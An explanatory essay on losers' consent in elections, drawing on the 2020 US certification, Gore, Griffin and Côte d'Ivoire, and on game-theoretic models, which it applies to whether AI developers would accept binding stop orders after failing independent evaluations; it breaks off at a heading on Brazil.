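# Loser's consent, the 2020 US election certification, and whether AI developers would give up control after failing an evaluation

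## The question and the steps from a lost vote to a transfer of power

Loser's consent is the willingness of those who lose a fair contest to accept the result as binding. Political scientists use the term mostly for elections. Donald Trump, the sitting president, lost the US presidential election of November 2020 and did not accept the result. He claimed that fraud had caused his defeat, and on 6 January 2021 he repeated at a rally that he would never concede, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump pledges 'orderly transition' to Biden presidency* (2021). His term ended at noon on 20 January, and Joe Biden became president.

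Trump has continued to deny that he lost the 2020 election. Minutes after Congress finished counting the electoral votes, an aide posted a statement in which Trump promised an orderly transition "even though I totally disagree with the outcome of the election". PBS's *Trump says there will be an 'orderly transition' of power, acknowledges defeat* (2021) overstated the concession in its headline, since Trump had agreed to comply with the result but still rejected it. In July 2026, as president again, he repeated the denial in a televised address but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated votes (Associated Press, *Trump uses primetime address to again deny 2020 election loss*, 2026). *Lost, Not Stolen* (Danforth, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022), a report by eight conservatives, including two former senators and three former federal judges, had already examined all 64 court cases that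 Trump and his supporters brought in six states. It found that they had won only one, which involved far too few votes to change the result.

So Trump's agreement cannot explain why the presidency changed hands. The explanation must be the legal steps between the vote and the inauguration, and the people who carried them out.

A similar question now arises for AI developers, the companies that train advanced AI models and control their operation. Some of their own staff think the stakes are very high. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety methods, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above ten per cent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that estimate and two promises from September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed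 OpenAI to the same. Such access helps evaluators find problems, but it does not settle what happens if they find one and the company would rather carry on. The US government settled one earlier case by forcing Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 in June 2026.

What would make a developer give up control after failing an evaluation if it did not want to? No published work seems to compare that situation directly with a defeated president's, so this comparison draws on two separate literatures, one on elections and one on AI governance. The closest work is *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026), which connects losers' consent with AI but treats citizens as the losers. In an experiment with 181 people, all of whom saw decisions go against their stated preferences, an interactive display of other participants' experiences raised trust and the perceived legitimacy of the process. A company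 with a commercial reason to ignore a result is in a different position from those participants.

### Who acts between election day and noon on 20 January

American voters choose 538 electors, who elect the president, and a candidate needs 270 of their votes to win. *The Electoral College*, a guide by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, explains that in 48 states and the District of Columbia the candidate with the most votes gets every elector. A lead of a few thousand votes in one state can therefore win a candidate ten or twenty electors.

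The first step after election day is the canvass, in which county officials (municipal officials in some states) account for every ballot and check that the totals include each valid vote. A board or an official then certifies the totals, formally declaring them final. This usually attracts little attention. Certification is a ministerial duty, which means that an official must perform it without using personal judgment. *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), a guide from Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on election law, traces this rule back more than a century. A board member who suspects fraud can say so, and candidates can sue, but the member has no power to hold back the totals, as some tried to do in 2020.

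State officials then add up the county totals and certify a winner, again by a date set in state law. Who certifies depends on the state. In Michigan a board of canvassers voted on certification, in Pennsylvania the secretary of state certified, and in Wisconsin both the governor and the head of the election board took part, according to a list by the community broadcaster WestfordCAT (2020).

The third actor is the governor. Federal law required each governor to send the Archivist of the United States a Certificate of Ascertainment under the state's seal, naming the winning and losing electors and the votes for each. The electors received six duplicates. *The Electoral College* (2020), a Congressional Research Service timeline for that year's election, explains why states also had a reason to finish early. If a state settled any dispute over its electors at least six days before they met,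 using procedures enacted before election day, Congress was to treat the result as conclusive. In 2020 this "safe harbor" deadline fell on 8 December. Congress had written the rule in 1887, after the disputed election of 1876, to leave such disputes to the states.

The electors met on 14 December, each delegation in its own state, and voted on paper. In July 2020 the Supreme Court had unanimously upheld the power of states to penalize electors who break a pledge to vote for the candidate their state's voters chose. By the Court's count, 32 states and the District of Columbia required a pledge, but only 15 of those states backed it with sanctions. Each delegation signed six certificates of its votes, so no single official could stop the count by losing a copy. One went to the vice president, two to the state's chief election officer, two to the Archivist and one to a federal judge. If neither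 the vice president nor the Archivist had received a copy by 23 December, the law directed the vice president to ask the state for another and to send a messenger to the judge for the copy held there.

Congress counts the electoral votes on 6 January, with the vice president presiding. Under the law at the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Counting Electoral Votes* (2020), the vice president opened the certificates, four members of Congress read and tallied them, and the vice president announced the result. A senator and a representative could together object in writing to a state's votes. The two chambers then debated separately for up to two hours and voted, and the objection failed unless both upheld it. Objections had forced such a debate only twice since 1887, in 1969 and 2005. Both objections failed, and the Senate rejected the second by 74 votes to 1.

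The procedure was weakest when a state sent in two rival lists of electors. If the chambers disagreed over which list to count, the one with the governor's certificate won, but it was unclear whether this tiebreaker covered every case. A month before the count, the election scholar Edward Foley called the wording "impenetrable or, at the very least, indeterminate", and Congress rewrote the wording in 2022. Precedent was somewhat reassuring, because two vice presidents had already presided over the counts of elections they had lost. In 1961, Richard Nixon proposed counting Hawaii's later certificate, which favored John F. Kennedy, and in 2001, Al Gore ruled on the objections to Florida's votes.

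The last step is the end of the president's term, which the Twentieth Amendment to the Constitution sets at noon on 20 January. Every earlier step requires someone to act, but the president's authority expires then even if nobody does anything.

The losing candidate has no part in any of these steps. American law requires no signature from the loser, and a concession (a loser's public statement that the other side won) has no legal effect on who takes office. Conceding is a custom that Nixon and Gore followed, and Danforth and colleagues complain that Trump broke it. A sitting president also holds no post in the sequence, although the vice president does, and in 2020 he had run on the same losing ticket. But an incumbent has influence over the people who hold those posts, and Trump used that influence.

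### Dates and margins

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | Voters choose electors |
| 20–30 November | Georgia, Michigan, Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Arizona certify Biden's win |
| 8 December | Safe-harbor deadline |
| 14 December | Electors vote: 306 for Biden, 232 for Trump |
| 23 December | Deadline for the electors' certificates to arrive |
| 6 January 2021 | Congress starts to count at 1 p.m.; Trump's supporters storm the Capitol |
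| 7 January | Congress finishes at 3:44 a.m.; Trump promises an orderly transition |
| 20 January | Trump's term ends at noon and Biden takes office |

The attack on the Capitol stopped the count for more than six hours, OPB (2021) reported. When members returned, they considered objections to Arizona's and Pennsylvania's votes. Neither chamber upheld either objection, according to the National Archives' *2020 Electoral College Results*.

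Biden's lead in the electoral vote looks comfortable. In several of the states that produced it, the lead was thin.

| State | Electoral votes | Biden's margin | Share of votes cast | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 16 | 11,779 | 0.2% | 20 November |
| Arizona | 11 | 10,457 | 0.3% | 30 November |
| Wisconsin | 10 | 20,682 | 0.6% | 30 November |
| Pennsylvania | 20 | 80,555 | 1.2% | 24 November |
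| Michigan | 16 | 154,188 | 2.8% | 23 November |

The Arizona and Michigan margins come from Danforth and colleagues. Wisconsin's comes from state returns in a collection at MIT, which the data site Akashic republishes. Pennsylvania's comes from *2020 Presidential Election* on the state's own site, Pennsylvania Elections. Pennsylvania's total leaves out mail ballots that arrived in the three days after the polls closed. Georgia's margin is the one after its final recount.

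To change the outcome through Georgia, Arizona, Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Michigan, Trump's supporters had to reverse the result in at least three of them, each with its own officials, courts and deadlines. Even if Trump had gained both Pennsylvania and Michigan, Biden would still have had 270 electors, the minimum for a majority. Trump lost Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by a combined 42,918 votes. Their 37 electors would have tied the candidates at 269 each, and the House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with one vote for each state's delegation.

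### What an AI developer would have to give up

An independent evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a company's safeguards, by a body the company does not control. It ends in an adverse finding if the model or the safeguards fall short of a stated standard. The finding does not oblige anyone to act unless it is followed by a stop order, which is a legally binding instruction to withdraw a model, restrict it or halt its training.

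It is clear what the loser of an election has to hand over, but a developer that fails an evaluation could have to give up any of three things. These differ a good deal in how much the developer would lose and in who has to cooperate.

The most visible is a model that customers already use. The developer can cut off access if the model runs on computers it controls, but it cannot recall the copies if it has published the model's files for anyone to download. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes an awkward case in between, in which US Central Command kept using Anthropic's model Claude during the strikes on Iran in early 2026, after the government had banned it. Claude was part of Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, and was too deeply embedded in classified systems for anyone to remove it quickly. In that case the government, rather than the developer,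 kept using the model, even though the government had issued the ban. A developer could fully accept an order to withdraw a model, and the model might still run.

A training run is the long computation, often on thousands of chips, that produces a new model. If a run is halted, the company loses time and its next product, but customers lose nothing they already have and may not know the run was under way. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single national project to build AI of human-level generality, makes halting a run a separate power. The US president could order an immediate stop to any run, while decisions on whether to use a finished model inside the project, or to give it access to more systems and data, would come at separate checkpoints. The proposal also cuts the data center off from outside networks for security. This rules out a remote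 off switch, so the president's order would have to go through a designated person inside. A company that took a model off the market could still train its successor or use the withdrawn model for its own research.

The third kind of authority is over the company itself or its model files. Whoever holds it decides what the company trains and releases, and who may copy, move or delete the files that make up a model. Of the three, only losing this authority resembles losing the presidency, because a president whose term ends loses all the powers of the office. A company that withdraws one model or stops one training run keeps its staff, computers and files, and can start work on the next model immediately. An order against a single model is more like a court ruling that strikes down one of a president's policies but leaves the president in office. The suspension of Fable 5 was a limited order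 of this kind, so Anthropic's response to it is weak evidence of what a developer would do if an adverse finding put control of the company at stake.

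## What loser's consent is, and how it differs from conceding and complying

Loser's consent means accepting that a decision is binding while thinking it is wrong. This is different from obeying the decision or agreeing with it. Nadeau and Blais (1993), in *Accepting the Election Outcome*, argue that losers consent when they recognize that the election procedure settled the matter legitimately, even though they dislike the outcome.

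Nadeau and Blais studied the Canadian election of 1988. The Liberal majority in the Senate had held up a free-trade agreement with the United States until voters could decide, so the prime minister called an election. In the last week of the campaign, 42 per cent of Canadians supported the agreement and 45 per cent opposed it. The Conservatives, who had negotiated it, won. Nadeau and Blais examined whether people thought the government now had the right to implement it. Among those least involved in politics, 42 per cent said it did, compared with 54, 60 and 61 per cent at the three higher levels of participation. Participation may not have caused the difference, since the survey measured acceptance only once, after the vote, and active citizens may have trusted the system more to begin with.

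### The gap between winners and losers

The best-known study is a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson, André Blais, Shaun Bowler, Todd Donovan and Ola Listhaug. They used the European Values Study of 1999–2000 to compare 18 old democracies with 15 post-communist countries, according to *Losers' Consent*, a summary from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Losers scored lower than winners on every measure of support for the political system, including belief in the core principles of democracy. Losing reduced support more in the new democracies, and Anderson and his colleagues suggested this was because losers there had not yet learned to lose. Voters for the old Communist parties only partly fitted the pattern. They supported the democratic system less than other voters did but had at least as much confidence in parliament, perhaps because their parties could keep fighting there.

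The differences are modest. In another part of the book, Anderson and colleagues analyzed a survey of 11,815 people in the 15 countries then in the European Union. On a four-point scale of satisfaction with democracy, supporters of losing parties scored 0.14 points lower, and losers in newer democracies scored a further 0.15 points lower. Farrer and Zingher (2018) reran the analysis on a larger set of European surveys in *A global analysis of how losing an election affects voter satisfaction* and got almost the same figure for losing, 0.16.

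Proportional representation seemed to narrow the gap in Europe, but often not elsewhere. Under proportional rules, a losing party still wins seats in line with its votes and may bargain its way into a coalition, so its supporters lose less. Farrer and Zingher put the European gap at 0.12 points under proportional rules and 0.21 under rules that give each district a single winner. In Africa the gap was wider under proportional rules (0.33 against 0.21), as it was in Latin America. When they pooled 301,055 responses from four continents, proportional rules were associated with more satisfied losers only in countries that had been stable democracies for roughly 40 years. They argue that losers must first be able to count on further elections and on parties behaving predictably, which is close to the game theorists' account of why losers comply at all.

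A US presidential election fills only one office, so the runner-up gets no share of it and lacks the consolation that proportional rules give losers.

### Unhappy losers and losers who refuse

Most of this research measures satisfaction, but a voter can be dissatisfied with democracy and still accept every election result. Tomic, Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Winners' Restraint or Affective Majoritarianism?*, object to treating satisfaction and acceptance as the same. They argue that some disappointment among losers is inevitable. *Electoral Losers Revisited* similarly argues that losers have less reason than winners to support the system, but still have enough.

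Tomic and colleagues compared winners and losers across 35 elections in 30 countries. The two groups differed clearly in satisfaction but only slightly in support for democratic norms, such as protecting minorities from the majority and opposing leaders who bend the rules. Hostility between parties widened the difference in satisfaction but had no effect on the difference in support for norms. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but supporting either norm is not the same as accepting a defeat.

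Measures of satisfaction can miss losers' refusal to accept a result, as the United States shows. Dawson (2026), in *The development of the winner-loser gap*, assembled 1.24 million survey responses from 92 democracies. The gap in satisfaction between winners and losers nearly doubled between 1995 and 2024, from 5.5 to 10.3 percentage points, mainly because losers grew less satisfied. Dawson attributes about a quarter of the growth to weakening democratic institutions and found no clear effect of polarization. Yet the American gap shrank slightly because winners' satisfaction fell a little faster than losers', so the trend gave no reason to expect a crowd of losing voters to storm the Capitol.

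Some researchers have therefore asked losers directly. Nadeau, Bélanger and Atikcan used a survey of 1,514 people, taken days after Britain voted in 2016 to leave the European Union. Respondents said whether the government should accept the result or hold a second referendum. Among losing voters who said it should accept the result, 57 per cent were satisfied with democracy, compared with 52 per cent of winners and 37 per cent of losers who wanted another referendum. The researchers call losers who accepted the result "graceful" and those who wanted another referendum "sore". "Sore" seems harsh, since a person could think that Leave had won fairly and still want a vote on the terms of departure.

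Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026), in *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*, separated attitude from action. They showed 5,370 German adults five invented election results each and asked how acceptable each one was, from 0 to 10. Anyone who scored a result below five then rated how likely they were to join a protest against it. Respondents scored 55 per cent of the results below five, but leaned towards protesting against only 23 per cent. Who won mattered most. Green supporters gave results an average of 5.52 when the far-right AfD was kept out of government and 2.46 when it was included. AfD supporters' scores differed much less, averaging 5.02 when the Greens were kept out and 4.42 when they were included.

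The invented results gave no hint of fraud, so doubts about the count are very unlikely to explain the low scores. The word "acceptable" is ambiguous, and many respondents probably meant that they would hate the resulting government. Germans seem unlikely to refuse to be bound by more than half of plausible election results.

### What supporters take from their leader

*Restoring Losers' Consent* (Germer 2021), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, collected American polls on the same problem. After the Florida recount of 2000, 30 per cent of losing voters refused to accept the outcome. In 2016, 23 per cent of losing voters thought Trump was not the legitimate president. In November 2020, with Trump alleging fraud, 77 per cent of Republicans considered Biden's victory illegitimate, and the following April 55 per cent still did not regard Biden as the legitimate president.

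Trump's claims probably explain a good part of the jump in 2020. But the pollsters asked different questions, and the later polls covered Republicans rather than everyone who had voted for the loser. Polls like these also cannot separate the effect of a leader's claims from the effect of losing.

It is also unclear what people meant by their answers. Some Republicans who called Biden illegitimate must have thought that officials had falsified the count. Others may have been taking their party's side or expressing dislike of Biden in a telephone poll, where their answers had no consequences for them. The difference matters a great deal for predicting whether people will obey a new government, but one such question cannot distinguish the two groups.

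One experiment tested how a message from a "good loser" affects others on the losing side. Participants whose side had lost a decision rated it 0.93 points less fair than participants whose side had won, who gave it an average of 4.79. A generic "good loser" message changed the losing side's ratings by about the same amount, according to the experiment's appendix, *S.I. 3 Effects on losers*. This suggests that a leader who refuses to lose well withholds something valuable, although a short message in an experiment is very different from two months of rallies and lawsuits.

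The midterm elections of November 2026 showed that supporters do not always follow a leader who disputes a result. As the scale of the Democratic victory became clear on election night, Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results (CNN, quoted in Political Wire, *‘Voter Fraud-Industrial Complex’ Faces Existential Crisis*, 2026). Within a week he was casting doubt on them (Schneid, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*, 2026). Most Republicans did not join in, according to Klawans (*The midterm rout could be the end of GOP election fraud claims*, 2026). In Arizona, a center of the fraud theories after 2020, a county official told fellow Republicans the day after the vote that election denial had to stop (News From The States, *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results*, 2026). The defeat was heavy and Trump's own office was not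 on the ballot, so this is weak evidence of how the party would react to a narrow presidential loss.

### Belief, consent, concession and compliance

Consenting to a result and conceding defeat are different from believing the result (thinking it is correct) and from complying with it (doing what it requires).

Researchers do not always distinguish consent from compliance. Tomic and colleagues, following the 2005 book, define consent as accepting the result, recognizing the winner's right to carry out its policies, and abiding by those policies. Including compliance in the definition causes few problems in a study of voters, who have no office to hand over, but it would leave no way to describe a president who leaves on time and never accepts that he lost.

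Politicians also treat them as the same thing. Stacey Abrams, the Democrat who lost the 2018 election for governor of Georgia, refused to concede because, she said, "Concession means to say that the process was fair." Gore and Griffin both conceded without saying the process was fair.

| Loser | Belief | Consent | Concession | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Gore, 2000 | Disagreed with the ruling that settled the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
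| Donald Trump, 2020 | No | No | No | Left when his term ended |
| Jefferson Griffin, 2024 | Disagreed in part with the ruling against him | Yes, by his own account | Yes, after six months | Yes |

Gore lost the presidency when the US Supreme Court stopped a manual recount in Florida. On 13 December 2000 he told the country, "While I strongly disagree with the court's decision, I accept it" (CBS News, *Text Of Gore's Concession Speech*). He gave national unity and the strength of American democracy as his reasons for conceding, and neither depends on whether the court was right. The Brookings Institution commentary *Gore's dignity and rightful disagreement* praised him for not hiding his disagreement.

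It was also his second concession. Gore had called George W. Bush on election night to concede and then called back to retract his concession, which is why he joked in the speech that he had promised not to call back this time. The retraction was awkward, but he lost no legal rights by it.

Jefferson Griffin, a Republican appeals judge in North Carolina, is a harder case. On election night in November 2024, he seemed to be winning a seat on the state's supreme court by about 10,000 votes. His lead disappeared as counties counted provisional and absentee ballots, and the Democratic incumbent, Allison Riggs, finished 734 votes ahead out of more than 5.5 million. The Assembly (2025), a North Carolina news site, reported that two recounts confirmed her lead.

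Griffin then challenged more than 65,000 ballots. State courts reduced the dispute to between 1,675 and 7,000 ballots, most of them from military and overseas voters who had not supplied photo identification. On 5 May 2025 Richard Myers, a federal judge appointed by Trump, ordered the state to certify Riggs's win. The military and overseas voters had followed the rules in force at the time, and Griffin had challenged their ballots only in certain Democratic-leaning counties. "You establish the rules before the game," Myers wrote. He delayed the order for seven days so that Griffin could appeal.

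Griffin conceded two days later. He said he did not "fully agree" with the court's analysis but respected its holding and would not appeal. He still maintained that the election board had broken state law (Robertson, 2025, *GOP candidate concedes long-unsettled NC court election to Democratic incumbent*).

Going to court is compatible with consent, because courts are part of the procedure for settling an election. Griffin's statement also reads much like Gore's. But The Assembly judged that Griffin had "few cards left to play" and that an appeal was unlikely to succeed. He may have accepted the court's authority, or he may have run out of useful options. We could tell which only if he had faced a ruling he had a good chance of overturning.

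Trump only complied, but his case is the most useful for thinking about AI developers because he already held the office when he lost the election, much as a developer already controls a model when it fails an evaluation. Gore and Griffin were trying to obtain an office, so giving up meant ending their lawsuits.

Leaders can concede defeat even where losing voters are dissatisfied. In African surveys from 2005 to 2009, Farrer and Zingher found that losing voters were 0.45 points less satisfied than winning voters, the widest gap of the four regions under the original method. Yet in 2024 several African incumbents lost, conceded and oversaw smooth transfers of power, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) called that year's run of opposition victories a new high for the continent.

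### A company that disputes an evaluation and switches its model off

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a model's safeguards fall short of the required standard. The company replies that the test was badly designed, but withdraws the model the same afternoon. It has complied without believing the finding or conceding that the model failed. An observer can't tell from what the company did that afternoon whether it has consented.

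A developer that complies after failing an evaluation might regard the evaluator's findings as binding even when they are mistaken, as Gore regarded the Supreme Court's decision. It might also comply because it fears a fine, or because it has a better model ready and little to lose. Its motive would affect whether it still complied later, when ignoring a finding had few consequences or the model at stake was more valuable.

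Safety does not require the company to agree with the result. Evaluators make mistakes, and a developer that explains publicly why a test was flawed may be helping everyone. According to *Losers' consent in a deliberative assembly*, winners and losers also react differently when experts make the decision instead of voters. If companies are like citizens in this respect, those that fail will tend to find the evaluation less fair than those that pass, even if it was sound. A company's protest is therefore weak evidence that the test was bad or that the company will resist.

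A public admission is also riskier for a company than for a candidate. Gore could concede without legal risk, but a developer that announces "our model failed" may give customers, investors and litigants something to use against it. Its lawyers might advise against the admission even if its engineers fully agreed with the finding, so a refusal to concede is weaker evidence of what a company believes than of what a candidate believes.

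Later conduct is a better guide to consent. Anderson and colleagues wrote that losers must accept the decision and then be willing "to play again next time". For a developer, playing again would mean giving the same evaluator the same access to its next model, rather than looking for a more lenient one. It would also mean respecting the purpose of the finding in cases the order didn't cover. A company that cut off its customers but kept running the model for its own research might comply with a narrowly worded order while showing very little consent.

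## When accepting defeat is in the loser's interest

In *Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (1991) wrote that "Democracy is a system in which parties lose elections," and asked why the losers accept this. A 2023 explainer on the political science site Good Authority noted that their acceptance is most surprising when the loser is the government, which still seems to control the army. Przeworski answered that losers accept defeat when it serves them better than fighting. A rule that people follow for this reason is self-enforcing. Nobody has to make them obey it, because breaking it would leave them worse off.

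### The value of another chance

Defeat in a working democracy is temporary. The losers can run again, negotiate with the winners, lobby officials and go to court. In a later essay, *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, Przeworski reduced the argument to a coin toss that decides whether the government stays or leaves. The winner gets more than half of what is at stake, the loser gets the rest, and they toss again at the end of the term. A loser who accepts the result gets the smaller share now plus the expected value of all the later rounds, while a loser who rebels gets the expected value of a fight. If accepting is worth more to the loser than rebelling, and tossing again is worth more to the winner than holding on to office without a toss, both follow the rule even if neither likes democracy.

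*Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) models two parties that can fight for permanent power, though fighting destroys part of the value of governing. Suppose a party backed by the army would win a fight nine times in ten, and the fight would destroy a fifth of that value. The party will stick with elections only if it has at least a 72 per cent chance of winning them. If the fight would destroy half the value, a 45 per cent chance is enough. The danger therefore comes from a party that would probably win a fight but is unlikely to win elections.

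Przeworski thought that a vote count, unlike a coin toss, shows both sides roughly how many people would resist and over what, which helps them predict how a fight would go. He admitted that this prediction becomes less reliable once professional armies matter more than the number of people on each side.

His evidence was how long democracies survived. At the time he wrote, no democracy had fallen in a country with an income per head above $6,055 (in 1985 dollars), Argentina's level in 1976. Below $1,000, a democracy's expected lifespan was about eight years. Przeworski (2005), in *Democracy as an equilibrium*, explained this pattern by arguing that people in a rich country have too much to lose by turning against democracy. Democracies also fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the seats in the legislature, which fits the idea that losers need a real chance of winning next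 time. Losers in rich countries may still try to overturn the result, as the defeated US president did in 2020, when the country's income was far above the threshold.

Svitlana Chernykh tested the argument more directly in *When Will Parties Comply with Electoral Results?* (2011), which studied what losing parties did after elections in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union between 1990 and 2009. She found that their chances of winning future elections mattered most in how they responded to defeat. Her later book covers 270 elections in 22 countries of the region. She told Coty-Fattal (2024), in *Q&A with Svitlana Chernykh*, that parties were more likely to take a dispute outside the law, for instance to the streets, when the election rules had been changed before the vote. That makes sense if a rule change leads the losers to expect more changes before the next election. Parties outside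 the government were also more likely than governing parties to reject a result, so an incumbent who refuses, as Trump did, is a less typical case.

### How others make a violator pay

The chance of another election may satisfy an opposition party, but a president who has lost is already in office and will leave only if staying looks worse. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats punishing a ruler who stays as a coordination problem among citizens. A large enough crowd can bring the ruler down, but someone who resists alone gets hurt and changes nothing, so each person wants to know what the others will do before acting.

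In Fearon's model, elections help citizens coordinate protests against a ruler. The ruler divides a budget among the citizens and keeps whatever is left. Each protester loses something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough people join. If citizens see only their own share, and small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can take everything, because nobody knows whether the neighbors have a grievance too. An election on a fixed date solves this because everyone can see whether the vote took place and learn from the count how many people are unhappy. If the ruler cancels the vote or ignores the result, the whole population gets the same signal to protest at the same moment.

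Elections also prevent many unnecessary rebellions. Suppose that bad luck ruins one year in five even under an honest ruler. If citizens can only remove a ruler by rebelling, they have to rebel in each of those years, because otherwise a ruler could steal the money and blame bad luck. If they can vote, they can dismiss the ruler instead and rebel only if the ruler refuses to go, and a ruler who expects them to rebel will leave.

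Fearon thought Przeworski had missed that if elections only share out turns in office, a coin toss or a fixed rotation could do that more cheaply.

*Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) models an election as a non-binding, noisy public measure of the incumbent's popularity. The 50 per cent line still matters, because citizens can settle on it as the threshold below which they all protest if the incumbent stays. An incumbent just below the line then leaves at once, expecting crowds, and one just above it stays. This pattern tends to hold when elections are very informative and citizens are not too polarized. Otherwise, incumbents often wait to see how big the protests get. The United States in 2020 had a well-documented count, but also a very polarized public.

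### What an independent announcement adds

Fearon wrote that subtle fraud is the weak point in this arrangement. People who have different impressions of whether the count was honest cannot easily act together, and a ruler can exploit that by cheating in small steps. A trusted body that announces the result gives people a common reference. *Information and Self-Enforcing Democracy*, a study of international election observers, found that protests were more likely and lasted longer after observers had criticized an election. It argues that credible observers also discredit the protests of sore losers.

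*Third-party actors and the success of democracy* (Chernykh and Svolik, 2015) examines when electoral commissions, courts and observers change what politicians do. These bodies help most in close elections, where the threat of a confrontation alone is not enough to make the loser comply. Even a body that leans moderately towards the incumbent can help, and it may be the only kind that both sides will accept.

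Having several such bodies does not always help. Morrison, Savun and colleagues found in *Competing Verdicts* (2023) that when observer missions disagree, people become less certain about whether there was misconduct and whether the observers are reliable.

### A simple version with numbers

The formula below is a simplification for illustration, and none of these authors uses it in this form. A loser should accept defeat when

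L ≥ qW − (1 − q)C

Accepting defeat is in the loser's interest when q, the chance that refusing succeeds, is below (L + C)/(W + C). Here L is the value of accepting, including the chance of winning later, W is the value of keeping power, and C is the penalty for a failed attempt to keep it. If q equals this threshold, accepting and refusing have the same expected value, and if q is higher, the loser does better by refusing.

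Suppose keeping power is worth 100. A loser who has an even chance of winning next time, and who discounts that prize by a fifth because of the wait, values acceptance at 40. If a failed attempt to keep power carries a penalty of 50, the loser should refuse to accept defeat only if the chance of success is above 90/150, or 60 per cent. Without the penalty, this threshold falls to 40 per cent. If the loser also expects only a one-in-eight chance of winning next time, acceptance is worth 10 and the threshold falls to 10 per cent, so even an attempt that will probably fail can be worth making.

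The effect of a penalty depends on which act it punishes. Prison for trying to overturn an election raises C and discourages the attempt, but prison for anyone who leaves office, perhaps because the successor jails opponents, lowers L and encourages it. In a passage that SSRC's *Anxieties of Democracy and Distribution* quotes, Seymour Martin Lipset had argued by 1960 that groups facing serious losses if they leave office will try to keep it by any means they have.

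The formula leaves out bargaining. *Post-Election Disputes in Democracies* reports that losers have disputed 21 per cent of democratic presidential elections since the current era of democratization began in the 1970s, and argues that losing parties do so to make the winner negotiate. Such a loser may refuse to accept defeat even with almost no hope of taking office. The formula also assumes that losers judge q correctly, but a president surrounded by loyal advisers may misjudge it.

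### Do norms and character matter?

One objection is that some people accept defeat because they think it is right. Gore and Trump both lost close American elections and behaved very differently, and payoffs probably don't explain all of the difference.

Przeworski wrote that he knew of no evidence that taking part in a vote makes people comply with the result. In *Why do Political Parties Obey the Election Results?* he called cultural explanations "highly unlikely", because self-interest was enough to explain compliance. Fearon argued that the temptations of power are strong, so a system that works only under virtuous leaders offers little protection. Virtue may not even help, because in a bitter contest almost any faction can convince itself that keeping the other side out is right.

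That last point seems right, but Przeworski's evidence doesn't prove it. Rich countries may have stronger democratic norms as well as more to lose, and his survival figures can't separate the two. Chernykh's findings are mixed. A party's ideology and history affected whether it rejected a result, which suggests that parties with similar prospects can behave differently. But she also notes that one Mexican party, the PRD, complied after some elections and protested in the streets after others, which a fixed party character cannot explain.

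Other people's norms also affect whether refusing to accept defeat is in the loser's interest. A president who cares nothing for the rules still faces a low q if soldiers, judges and clerks do care. In 2020, several officials whose help Trump needed refused to give it, and not all of their reasons were material. The loser's own character probably matters most when refusing would otherwise be in their interest.

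### Côte d'Ivoire: a clear announcement and a war

*The Dilemma of Compliance* (Chernykh 2024) reports that losers disputed more than 25 per cent of elections between 2012 and 2022. The conflict over the presidential runoff in Côte d'Ivoire on 28 November 2010 is one of the best-documented election disputes, and among those that ended worst.

Côte d'Ivoire had been split since a civil war in 2002, with the government controlling the south and rebels the north. The electoral commission found that the president, Laurent Gbagbo, had lost to Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister, by 45.9 per cent to 54.1. *Cote d'Ivoire's Post-Election Crisis* (Cook 2011) describes how a commission member whom Gbagbo had nominated tore up the results on live television as a spokesman was about to read them out. The commission then missed its three-day deadline. The Constitutional Council, most of whose members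 Gbagbo or a close ally had nominated, cited the delay to void the commission's announcement of the result. It also annulled votes in northern departments (nine according to the UN, seven according to Cook) and declared Gbagbo the winner with 51.45 per cent.

The United Nations also announced the result independently, because Ivorian leaders had asked it to certify the election under a 2005 peace agreement. Choi Young-jin, who headed the UN mission, checked the result in three ways, which the mission explained to reporters (UNOCI, 2010). Staff at 721 polling stations telephoned in the results posted there, 19 other staff collected the regional totals, and a team of 120 worked in shifts to check about 20,000 tally sheets for signs of fraud. All three methods gave nearly the same result. In his *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round*, Choi (2010) added that Ouattara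 would have won even if every complaint from Gbagbo's side had been correct.

Gbagbo stayed in office, and he and Ouattara each held an inauguration and appointed a government. Foreign governments imposed sanctions, and West African states threatened to intervene. Full-scale fighting began in early March 2011 (Congressional Research Service, *Côte d'Ivoire Post-Gbagbo*, 2011). On 10 April UN and French forces attacked heavy weapons at Gbagbo's residence from the air, and Ouattara's troops captured him the next day (Security Council Report, *Update Report No. 3*). A UN commission of inquiry traced the crisis to Gbagbo's refusal to accept the result and estimated that some 3,000 people may have been killed (UN Human Rights Council, 2011).

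The theory might still explain Gbagbo's refusal, even though the margin was more than eight points and the announcement was very clear. Gbagbo depended on his own soldiers and supporters, and they had a rival verdict from the body with the constitutional power to declare the winner. He also held the south, so he could reasonably think he might succeed, and after a civil war he had little reason to count on a fair chance next time. That would mean a high q and a low L. But this explanation comes after the fact, and a determined defender of the theory could find a low L behind almost any refusal.

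Choi's certification helped foreign governments unite behind Ouattara and gave them grounds for acting against Gbagbo, but it took a war to remove Gbagbo. Fearon's model assumes that no outside power enforces the result. That is usually true, but in Côte d'Ivoire UN and French forces helped enforce it.

The penalty was uncertain even then. The International Criminal Court acquitted Gbagbo of crimes against humanity in 2019, and its appeals chamber confirmed the acquittal two years later (ICC, 2021). He had spent more than seven years in custody by the 2019 verdict.

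### Brazil: a narrow loss and a transfer

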